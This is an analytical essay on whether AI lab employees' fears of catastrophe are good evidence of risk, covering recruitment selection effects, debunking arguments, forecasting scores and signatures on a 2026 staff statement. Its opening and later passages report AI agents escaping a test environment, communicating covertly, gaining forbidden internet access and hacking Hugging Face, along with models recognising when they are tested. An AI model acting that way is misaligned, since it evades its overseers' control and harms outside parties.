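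The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a well-documented case of insiders knowing about a problem before the public did. AI agents that the company was testing escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into outside companies' systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an improvised message board and that agents were getting forbidden internet access. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, but the public didn't learn that the trouble went back to May until OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August, about ten weeks after the team had noticed it.

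Other people inside OpenAI knew much less. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible on 20 July and said so the following day, so its staff learned this about a day before the public.

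Someone who works at a lab doesn't necessarily know everything the lab knows, and knows even less about its rivals. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Coxon was working at Anthropic by then, so he may have learned of the incident much as everyone else did.

The lead in another recent case was also short. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model, on 28 August and told reporters about it 11 days later, on 8 September. Staff must have known of the preparations for longer, though. These examples probably understate the usual lead, because they leave out anything the labs have never disclosed. Still, a lead of a few weeks or months matters far more for a warning about the next model than for an estimate of the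 risk over ten years.

Outsiders also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Marks's thread mentions agents hacking their way out of test environments, which had been in the news for seven weeks. A reader who became more worried in July because of the OpenAI incident has no reason to worry more because Marks cites it.

Some knowledge may stay inside the labs longer because it is hard to write down. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. A published report can describe that behaviour, but someone who sees it every day may have a better sense of how common it is and how badly the attempted fixes work.

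Changes in what insiders believe may therefore be more informative than the beliefs themselves. Axios talked with dozens of people at the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". If the same people became more afraid, the fears they had when they joined can't fully explain the change. Altman had sounded calmer by 2024, but he called the July incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said the industry might have to pace AI development. He seems to have been responding to the incident, but it soon became public, and people who had never seen an unreleased model also became more anxious that summer. To attribute the change to private information, an outsider would need to know that staff grew worried before the news came out, or grew more worried than the news could explain.

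### Why senior staff might worry more

"In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," Marks wrote. Senior staff are more likely to see results from several teams, reports of security failures and plans for the next models. If they are more concerned because they know more, their concern is some of the best evidence in the dispute that the risk is serious.

Marks was writing in a personal capacity and gave no figures. He didn't say whether "senior" meant rank or years of service, or how much he knew about other companies. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gives some support to the idea that insiders become worried through experience. In a press interview excerpted in the forum post *Notable quotes*, he describes thoughtful recruits who were sceptical of long-term dangers, then found the systems "much more capable" than they had expected and became concerned about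 safety. But they had also started working every day among people who were already concerned, so we can't tell from his account how much of the change was due to the models and how much to their colleagues.

Coxon's comparison of his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a rough way to separate these explanations. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes much better, though both companies were building some of the most powerful models in the world. If seeing such models was what frightened people, staff at both companies should have been about equally frightened. The difference points towards culture or recruitment as the explanation. This is one man's impression, and he spent far longer at OpenAI, but it counts against the most flattering reading of Marks's remark.

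The pattern Marks describes could also be due to Anthropic's founders, since Amodei, at least, was worried long before the company existed. Suppose the twenty most senior people at a lab arrived thinking the risk was 30%, everyone else arrived thinking it was 10%, and nobody ever changed their mind. An observer would see exactly the same pattern, but couldn't infer anything from it about what senior people had learned at work.

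A lab could find out why its employees are worried by surveying them confidentially. The survey would ask all employees for the probability of one clearly defined outcome when they join and every six months afterwards, and record their rank, length of service and access to internal material. If information causes the worry, a new researcher with wide access should be more worried than a long-serving accountant with none, even allowing for what each believed on arrival. Opinions should also shift after events that only some staff know about. For example, the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in late May should have become more worried before its colleagues did. If culture is the cause, worry should grow with years of service, regardless of access. If the founders explain the pattern, it should disappear when the analyst excludes them and the earliest recruits. Marks cited no data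 of this kind.

### Which parts of the extinction claim insiders can see

In the scenario that worries Hubinger, somebody builds AI far more capable than people, its developers fail to align it, humanity loses control of it, and everyone dies. Each step depends on the ones before, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(extinction) = P(capability arrives) × P(alignment fails, given capability) × P(control is lost, given both) × P(everyone dies, given all three)

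This leaves out other routes, such as people using an obedient AI to kill, but it helps show where insiders have an advantage.

Insiders' private information is most useful for judging AI capabilities. Lab staff know how unreleased models perform, how much computing power the next ones will get and how much of their own work AI now does, so they have good evidence about the next model or two. Beyond that they are extrapolating, and an outsider can do the same from published results.

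Insiders such as Marks and Hubinger are very well placed to judge how well present alignment methods work. Marks says these methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. Insiders are less well placed to judge whether better methods will arrive in time, or whether present ones will fail on a much more capable system. Hubinger is frightened by systems that nobody has seen yet, rather than by the models he can examine, so his estimate has to rest largely on argument.

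The July incident is relevant evidence about loss of control. OpenAI's agents got past its barriers, and its monitoring did not reveal the break-in at Hugging Face for about a week. Insiders may know of near misses that never became public. But OpenAI eventually stopped the agents. Permanently losing control of a superintelligence would also depend on what governments, armies and other companies did, and lab staff have no special knowledge of that.

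Insiders have even less private information about the last step, whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. A lab may hold unpublished tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and those would bear on how an AI might kill many people. But no lab has observed how a superintelligence treats people. The arguments on both sides have been public for years, and Marcus's doubt about realistic scenarios is largely about this step.

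Suppose an outsider gives the four steps probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to 2%. Insiders then persuade the outsider to raise the first two to 90% and 60%, which brings the total to about 5%. If the outsider also adopts the insiders' view that the last step is 80% likely, the total rises to about 22%. Most of that increase comes from the step on which insiders have the least private information. If the outsider kept their original estimates for the last two steps, even complete certainty about the first two would raise the total to only 10%.

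### The complaint that Coxon disclosed nothing new

Several technology journalists thought Coxon had failed to use his position to provide specific evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he named no project that somebody could shut down and produced no emails or screenshots showing that leaders had ignored a warning. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected this to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no non-public information about the practices that worried him.

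The reply is that Coxon was objecting to where the race was leading, not alleging misconduct. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners", and nobody can produce a screenshot of something a company has not yet done. His remedy was a coordinated slowdown that might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. paddo concludes from Amodei's response that the two men disagreed only about what to do, never about the facts.

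This is a fair defence of Coxon's conduct, but it weakens the case for treating his warning as strong evidence. If the danger lies in a direction everyone can see, his three years inside the labs gave him less of an advantage in judging it. He mostly added the verdict of a technically skilled person who had seen the work up close and found the public arguments convincing. Specific claims would have been more useful, even if some had been wrong, because others could have checked them.

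Forlini thinks the lack of detail could have one benefit, because other researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to bring proof. If they speak up but are equally vague, outsiders will know that more researchers share the belief without having any more facts to check.

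## The case that insiders are sincere and wrong, in either direction

Lab staff can be honest and well informed and still misjudge the risk. Several well-known critics accept that staff believe their own warnings, but think working in AI distorts their judgement. Cal Newport, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think insiders exaggerate the danger, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think insiders play it down. Yoshua Bengio says he once played it down himself.

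### A faith in superintelligence

Newport starts with the systems that frighten people, which are agents. These are ordinary computer programs that prompt a large language model (LLM) for a next step, carry it out, record the result and prompt the model again. Millions of programmers use agents without much trouble. Newport cites OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work, which found no high-severity incident. By his account, the agents behind the summer's hacking attacks had a much riskier setup, with hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on what they could do, and long periods with nobody watching.

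Newport thinks the companies could stop developing this kind of agent and lose almost no revenue, so he looks for another motive. He guesses that it is what the writer Adam Becker calls a "technological salvation ideology", whose believers expect superintelligent AI either to heal the world or to destroy it. This would explain both the fear and the recklessness. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published the next day, Newport adds that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do along the way. Conversations with sources connected to the companies have strengthened his view, though he allows that OpenAI may also have wanted an impressive test result before selling shares to the public.

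Ordinary rivalry could produce the same haste. One reader commented on the second essay that systems from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped their test environments, which would be odd if the cause were peculiar to OpenAI and Anthropic. Insiders also know about the charge that their thinking is religious. Eight months before Newport's essays, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and complained about people who had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. But he also called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which is close to the attitude Newport objects to.

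### Whether the labs could build it

Newport's explanation is much weaker if superintelligence is coming, because the staff's preoccupation with it would then be reasonable. He says these companies won't build it. He thinks that nobody knows how to build such a machine, that it may be impossible, and that enlarging LLMs won't be nearly enough. He considers the idea that models will design far more capable successors a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

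Progress since then has counted against him. The reader who mentioned Kimi K3 also pointed out that the best models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of non-verbal reasoning, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, the computer-checkable proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. More proofs followed quickly, some from Google.

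There is less public evidence about self-improvement. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed a new sentence in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States. Anthropic warns there that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so the word "may" commits them to little. Even so, Anthropic has to answer to regulators for its wording, and it now treats faster AI-driven research as a near-term possibility.

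A model that proves great theorems is not yet a superintelligence in Hubinger's sense. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step, and nobody can check a business plan or a military campaign that way. Newport also never lists the innovations he thinks are missing, so it is hard to say what result would show that the labs had found them. But his main reason for thinking that lab staff had fallen for a fantasy was his belief that LLMs are "jagged and limited", and that reason is much weaker than it was in September. His forecast of near-term harm has held up better. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and by early November Mowshowitz had reported that the model GLM 5.3 had compromised the Firefox browser.

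Newport is probably right that many computer scientists without formal ties to Silicon Valley share his doubts. But the mostly academic researchers in the survey Alexander cites were often worried too, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, which an ideology confined to two companies can't explain.

### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have an explanation that also applies to academics. Their main argument, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), is about how a forecaster could justify a figure like 10% to a sceptic.

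An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents involving similar drivers. People have compared extinction by AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these comparisons provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. An astronomer can justify a probability with a theory. We have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how their frequency falls as their energy rises, so we can estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur without having recorded any. We have no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

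Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record is poor evidence that someone can estimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this changes only about one in a hundred of G's forecasts and barely worsens G's score on those.

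Call G's minimum ε, which here is 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking forecasts, F's average advantage is about ε². Luck makes the difference between their average scores over N forecasts vary by roughly √(0.1/N). F's advantage becomes visible only when that variation is much smaller than ε², which requires

N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

With the Brier score, another common measure, N is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion forecasts, which is more than any human forecaster will ever make. The logarithmic score also has no upper limit on its penalty for setting a probability too low, since someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.1% and 1% therefore has a reason to say 1%.

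Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers' guesses about the risk are too high. One of the main reasons people enter the field is a belief that AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce it. Someone convinced that a technology is extremely powerful may rationally think it could go badly wrong. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment among people who work on AI safety.

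This is the weaker part of their case. They concede in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they leave out the reasons they might. They argue that people use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom, so the burden of proof falls on high estimates. That may be a good principle for governments, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether 10% is too high or too low. One reader of the essay also asked how they could be so unsure about the risk and still be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

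They expect AI to be a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy because firms, laws and habits change slowly. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity figures. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Unlike Newport, they allow for sudden jumps in what models can do, so the autumn's proofs are less of a problem for their view than for his.

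The July incident is more awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies while still being tested. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses this incident and several like it at length. They present their position as a middle ground between that of the cybersecurity community and that of AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

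### Talking oneself into tolerable odds

A guess can be too low as easily as too high, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that p(doom) figures are mostly intuition, but they find this frightening, because a structural engineer who could only guess whether a bridge would stand should not build it.

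Yudkowsky and Soares think insiders underestimate the risk partly because of who founded the labs. They spoke to many of the founders before the labs existed, and say almost all had seen the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal. In their account, people who took those arguments seriously didn't start AI companies, and those who did had "found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine". The reasons insiders give for the work have also changed. Engineers now say that if they don't build it, China will, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. The work continued while the justification changed, so the justification probably isn't why the work started.

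Another of their explanations is that people get used to horrifying numbers. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, at least ten thousand times that limit, and then described this as a 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they really expect to happen can all differ. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once gave his probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Someone could say this honestly without picturing their own friends dead. Altman fits this account well. He called AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015 but first felt a security breach "viscerally" in July 2026.

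Their story is more convincing about founders than about safety researchers such as Christiano, who was worried about AI long before he went back to OpenAI. It also can't show on its own that insiders' estimates are too low. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 1%, and someone who started at 50% talked themselves down to 10% to take a job. Their estimate would still be ten times too high. Yudkowsky and Soares think 10% is far too low because of their technical arguments about superintelligence. Their story about insiders' psychology only explains how clever people could have failed to accept those arguments.

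In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter dated 8 October, Bengio (2026) uses himself as the example. He addresses researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He writes that for years he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He stopped believing this when ChatGPT came out. Bengio was a university professor with no lab salary to bias him, and he misled himself simply because he loved the work.

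Bengio makes a different complaint about today's staff, which is that they are fatalistic. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control" but had accepted the race and kept their heads down. He doesn't say that they misjudge the danger. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told diplomats in September that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions", and he thought the speeches Altman and Amodei gave there were very similar to his own. If he is right, an insider's 10% could be a fair estimate of the risk if everyone carries on, but the insider could still be wrong to think that everyone must.

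Bengio grants that people inside the labs have more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay. He also has a stake in the matter. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he tells readers it needs "people like you". His account of his own past is still credible because it reflects badly on him, but it doesn't show how many current employees are making the same mistake.

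### "You only believe that because you work there"

Critics on both sides use what philosophers call debunking arguments, which explain why someone holds a belief by pointing to a cause unrelated to whether the belief is true.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned the origins of his own convictions in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He grew up in a communist family in Montreal, stayed on the left, and found it disturbing that a different childhood would probably have given him different convictions. He had a similar worry about his graduate training at Oxford, which he had chosen over Harvard. Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard students mostly rejected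 it. Both groups knew the arguments, and Cohen admitted that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had studied at Harvard.

Something similar could happen to two equally able computer science graduates if one joins Anthropic and the other joins Narayanan's colleagues at Princeton. Five years later, the first might have a p(doom) of 20% and the second might think such numbers are meaningless, even though each could explain the other's position well.

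Roger White argues in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that a history like this undermines a belief less than it seems to. All beliefs have causes, and many good ones began with an accident, such as which teacher a child happened to get. White suspects that much of the trouble in cases like Cohen's comes from disagreement. The fact that equally capable people reject the view is unsettling, but Cohen could have known it without thinking about where he had studied.

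Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), tries to say when a belief's history does matter. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. She argues that discovering such an influence should make people less confident to the extent that it gives them good reason, independent of the disputed belief, to think they are mistaken. She doesn't require people to prove independently that their judgement is sound. Nobody could do that for all of their beliefs at once, so the requirement would leave us unable to believe anything.

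C. S. Lewis used the term Bulverism for assuming that an opponent is wrong and skipping straight to explaining how they became so silly. By this standard, Newport's remarks about ideology carry little weight unless he can also show, on technical grounds, that the labs are wrong about what they can build. Yudkowsky and Soares depend on their technical arguments in the same way.

### Why outsiders lose more than the believer does

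A belief's history can matter much more to an outsider than to the person who holds it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, a pill makes anyone who takes it believe, correctly, that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you know that a friend believes this only because of the pill, you can't learn anything about the battle by asking them. They would have given the same answer if Napoleon had won, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The friend can still read a history book, just as a lab researcher can go back over the arguments about AI. But if the researcher's belief came about in a similar way, an outsider relying only on that belief has no evidence about the risk.

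Most influences are weaker than the pill, and their direction matters. Suppose that 90% of lab staff would be worried in a high-risk world if they responded only to the evidence, and 30% in a low-risk one. An employee is then three times as likely to be worried in the high-risk world. Now suppose that an ideology like the one Newport describes makes half of the calm employees worried in both worlds. The shares of worried staff rise to 95% and 65%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

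If half of the worried employees talk themselves out of their worry instead, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the share who are worried falls to 45% in the high-risk world and 15% in the low-risk one. The ratio is still 3, so a worried employee is as good a sign of danger as before. A calm employee is now a much weaker sign of safety, because calm employees are only about one and a half times as common in the low-risk world as in the high-risk one (85% against 55%), down from seven times (70% against 10%).

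So an outsider should give less weight to insiders' worry if they accept Newport's psychology, or to insiders' calm if they accept Yudkowsky and Soares's. Both influences may affect people at the same lab. If so, worry and calm are both weaker evidence, and there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

### The same argument against sceptics

Doubts about the danger can also have causes other than evidence. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to being one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were puzzled when interest in the essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They asked how reliable people's evidence could be if an update to a single product changed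 their view of where AI was going. They also observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

Sceptics can also have careers at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, due in 2027, and would find it awkward to change their minds before then. Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold the opposite view, have already published a book. Newport has argued against AI hype so much that he describes it as exhausting. Life is also more comfortable for people with no connection to AI if the warnings are false.

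Vavova's test doesn't disqualify people for having a motive or a background, because it requires an independent reason to suspect an error in each case. For example, the proofs of autumn 2026 count against Newport's claim about what LLMs can do, and they would count against it just as much if he had no audience to please.

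## How joining and leaving shape what lab staff believe

An AI company that promises to be careful is likely to attract people who already fear AI, much as a climate charity attracts people who already worry about the climate. The company could end up with a frightened staff even if nobody learned anything about the danger by working there.

### How a lab can fill with worried people

Suppose 10,000 researchers are qualified to work at AI labs, and 10% of them think the risk of catastrophe is high. A safety-minded lab appeals to these people, so 40% of them join it, while only 2% of the others do. The lab then has 400 worried staff (40% of 1,000) and 180 unworried staff (2% of 9,000). About 69% of its employees are worried, compared with 10% of the field, even though none of them has learned anything new or changed their mind.

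The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds of worry at the lab = odds of worry in the field × (share of the worried who join ÷ share of the others who join)

In the field, 1 person is worried for every 9 who are not. The worried are 20 times as likely to join the lab, so its staff has 20 worried people for every 9 who are not, or 69% worried. This calculation doesn't depend on the actual risk, so the share would be the same whether superintelligence were almost certain to kill everyone or almost certain to be harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an outsider who hears how worried the staff are should not change their estimate of the risk.

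That case is extreme because it assumes that 10% of the field would also be worried whatever the risk. Researchers everywhere can read papers and try the public models, so more of them might worry if the danger were real. Suppose 20% of the field would be worried in a high-risk world and 10% in a low-risk one. Finding that a randomly chosen researcher in the field is worried would then have a likelihood ratio of 2. With the same joining rates as before, 83% of the lab's staff would be worried in the high-risk world and 69% in the low-risk one, so the same finding about a randomly chosen employee would have a ratio of only about 1.2. Someone who knew the joining rates could use the share of worried staff to calculate the share of worried researchers in the field, but outsiders rarely know those rates.

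The 40% and 2% figures are invented, but Anthropic's history suggests that beliefs about risk do affect who joins. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, writes that former OpenAI staff founded the company because they thought OpenAI was too blasé about existential risk, so their worry predates Anthropic's models. All seven co-founders came from OpenAI, according to Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*.

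High pay attracts researchers who don't fear AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes researchers moving rapidly between rival labs for salaries like those of professional athletes, and for shares that can make early employees billionaires. If higher pay raises the share of unworried researchers who join the lab in the example from 2% to 8%, the lab has 720 unworried staff and 400 worried ones, and the worried share drops from 69% to 36%. An outsider might think that something had reassured the staff, when higher pay had only brought in more unworried people.

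Anthropic has grown fast enough for differences between earlier and later recruits to matter. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) estimates that it had 617 employees in 2023 and 4,747 in June 2026, so at least 87% of the June 2026 staff joined after the 2023 count. If later recruits came more for the money than earlier ones did, longer-serving staff would be more worried than newer staff, which may partly explain the pattern Marks noticed among senior colleagues.

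The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the typical Anthropic employee has been there about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. He based this on the company's age and growth, and Anthropic has not published a figure. If he is roughly right, half the staff have had less than nine months to learn anything frightening at Anthropic, though some will have learned such things at another lab. They probably held most of their current beliefs about AI when they arrived.

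### Who leaves, and who is heard afterwards

Resignations change the share of worried staff again. Suppose 25% of the lab's worried staff leave because they can no longer justify the work, and 5% of the unworried leave for ordinary reasons. The lab loses 100 worried people and 9 unworried ones. The worried share falls from 69% to 64% among the 471 who stay, but it is 92% among the 109 who left. Journalists who interview former staff will therefore meet a far more worried group than the one still at work, even though nobody's beliefs have changed since they joined.

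OpenAI lost several safety-minded people in 2024, including Kokotajlo in April and Leike in May. Anthropic lost Sharma in February 2026 and Coxon in September. By early October, Digital Market Reports had reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Each departure left the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, unless it also alarmed them.

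Some people who leave one lab go to another. Leike now works at Anthropic, as does William Saunders, another safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. If two labs each have 1,000 staff, 300 of them worried, and 100 worried people move from the first to the second, the share of worried staff falls from 30% to 22% at the first and rises to 36% at the second. An outsider comparing the two might think that staff at the second had seen something alarming, even though the total number of worried people hasn't changed. People also return to labs they left, as Christiano did when he rejoined OpenAI in September.

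The public then hears from only some of those who leave. A researcher who leaves Google for a higher salary at a rival has no reason to post about extinction risk, and few people would read a post explaining that the risk seemed tolerable. Hubinger agreed with Coxon publicly without leaving his job, but he spoke up only after Coxon's resignation prompted him.

### The July 2026 statement, company by company

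Employees of several rival labs published the Pacing the Frontier statement on 28 July 2026. It offers a rough check on Coxon's impression that Anthropic's staff took the danger more seriously than OpenAI's. The statement warns that once AI systems do much of the research, AI development may speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

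A GitHub user saved the list of signatories that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The copy has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August, the list had grown to 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Anthropic is also smaller than OpenAI, so the difference in rates is larger than the difference in counts. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes rates from the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided slightly later counts by the number of LinkedIn users who named each company as their employer. Other headcounts give quite different rates. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, has figures for OpenAI in *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) and for Google's main AI lab in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026).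 The Information, a technology news site, publishes organisation charts with much lower totals, about 3,000 for Anthropic in May and, in Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), about 4,500 for OpenAI in July.

| Company | Signatories in the 28 July copy | Rate using LinkedIn | Rate using workforce data | Rate using organisation charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.6% of 5,567 | 11.2% of 4,747 | 17.8% of 3,000 |
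| OpenAI | 330 | 3.2% of 10,473 | 3.3% of 10,021 | 7.3% of 4,500 |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% of 10,219 | 4.8% of 4,013 (DeepMind only) | no figure |

Some of these headcounts must be badly wrong, since OpenAI can't have had both 4,500 and 10,000 employees. The lower number may be out of date. Fortune (2026) reported the same number in March, when OpenAI was planning to grow to about 8,000. LinkedIn's count may be too high, because anyone can name OpenAI as their employer.

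Google's rate is even harder to estimate. Its signatories gave their employer as Google, and they include a security officer for Google Cloud, so DeepMind's headcount is too small a denominator. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 199,000 employees by mid-2026, according to FutureSearch. Using that headcount would make the rate about 0.1%, but most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier AI. Google's rate could therefore be higher or lower than OpenAI's. Trask gave no rate for Meta, whose 62 signatories range from the chief scientist of its AI division to a network engineer.

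The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable. Anthropic's rate is 2.4 to 3.4 times OpenAI's whenever both headcounts come from the same kind of source. Even with the largest headcount for Anthropic and the smallest for OpenAI, Anthropic's rate is higher, at 9.6% compared with 7.3%.

Differences in recruitment could easily produce that gap. By the LinkedIn figures, Anthropic has about 9 employees who didn't sign for each one who did, and OpenAI has about 31. To produce that difference, people inclined to sign would have to be about three times as likely as other recruits to choose Anthropic over OpenAI. That is much less than the factor of 20 it took to make 69% of staff worried at the safety-minded lab in the example.

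Private information explains the gap less well. A week before the statement was published, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and The Information reported that the hack had spooked OpenAI's employees. They were closer to the incident than anyone at Anthropic, but they signed at a lower rate. The hack may have changed more minds at OpenAI, from a lower starting point, but nobody measured staff opinion beforehand.

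Mowshowitz also noticed that the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing from the list, although its staff build large models too. Perhaps they worry less, they thought signing would displease Elon Musk, or the organisers knew nobody there.

### What a signature means

The signatures are a poor measure of how likely the signers think extinction is, because the statement never mentions extinction and gives no probabilities. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already signed a much blunter statement in 2023, a single sentence that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, as TIME reported.

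The 2026 statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could sensibly sign a request for a way to slow down in an emergency. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the statement, thinks its wording is deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views of the danger could all sign.

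Seventy signatories left comments, and their views differ, although each counts as one signature. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal", especially with no international governance. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the present pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, and an anonymous Google employee supported caution "even if the risk is very low".

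Signing was also easy at the two companies with the most signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki signed it. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios. Employees at either company had little to fear from agreeing with their bosses, and some may have felt they ought to. But Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. They probably are, but a sincere signature on this text is still weak evidence about p(doom).

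The missing signatures are even harder to interpret. On every estimate, more than 80% of Anthropic's staff had not signed by the evening of 28 July. Some will have disagreed, and others may have been on holiday, disliked petitions or not trusted the US government with the job. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on well-known people, who signed at a much higher rate than the 4% average across the three companies Trask counted. A list gathered that way would over-represent senior staff even if junior staff were just as worried.

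So the statement is good evidence that more than a thousand people across several rival labs are concerned enough about the pace of AI to sign it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's staff are more concerned than OpenAI's, though it fits what Coxon wrote in his resignation thread. It can't show how many employees at either company expect a catastrophe.

### The sorting of sceptics

People who defend the insiders can use the same argument against calm outsiders. Professional forecasters tend to be less worried about AI than safety researchers. But a forecaster who became convinced that AI might kill everyone would have a strong reason to leave forecasting and work on AI safety. The remaining forecasters would then be calm as a group partly because their worried colleagues had left.

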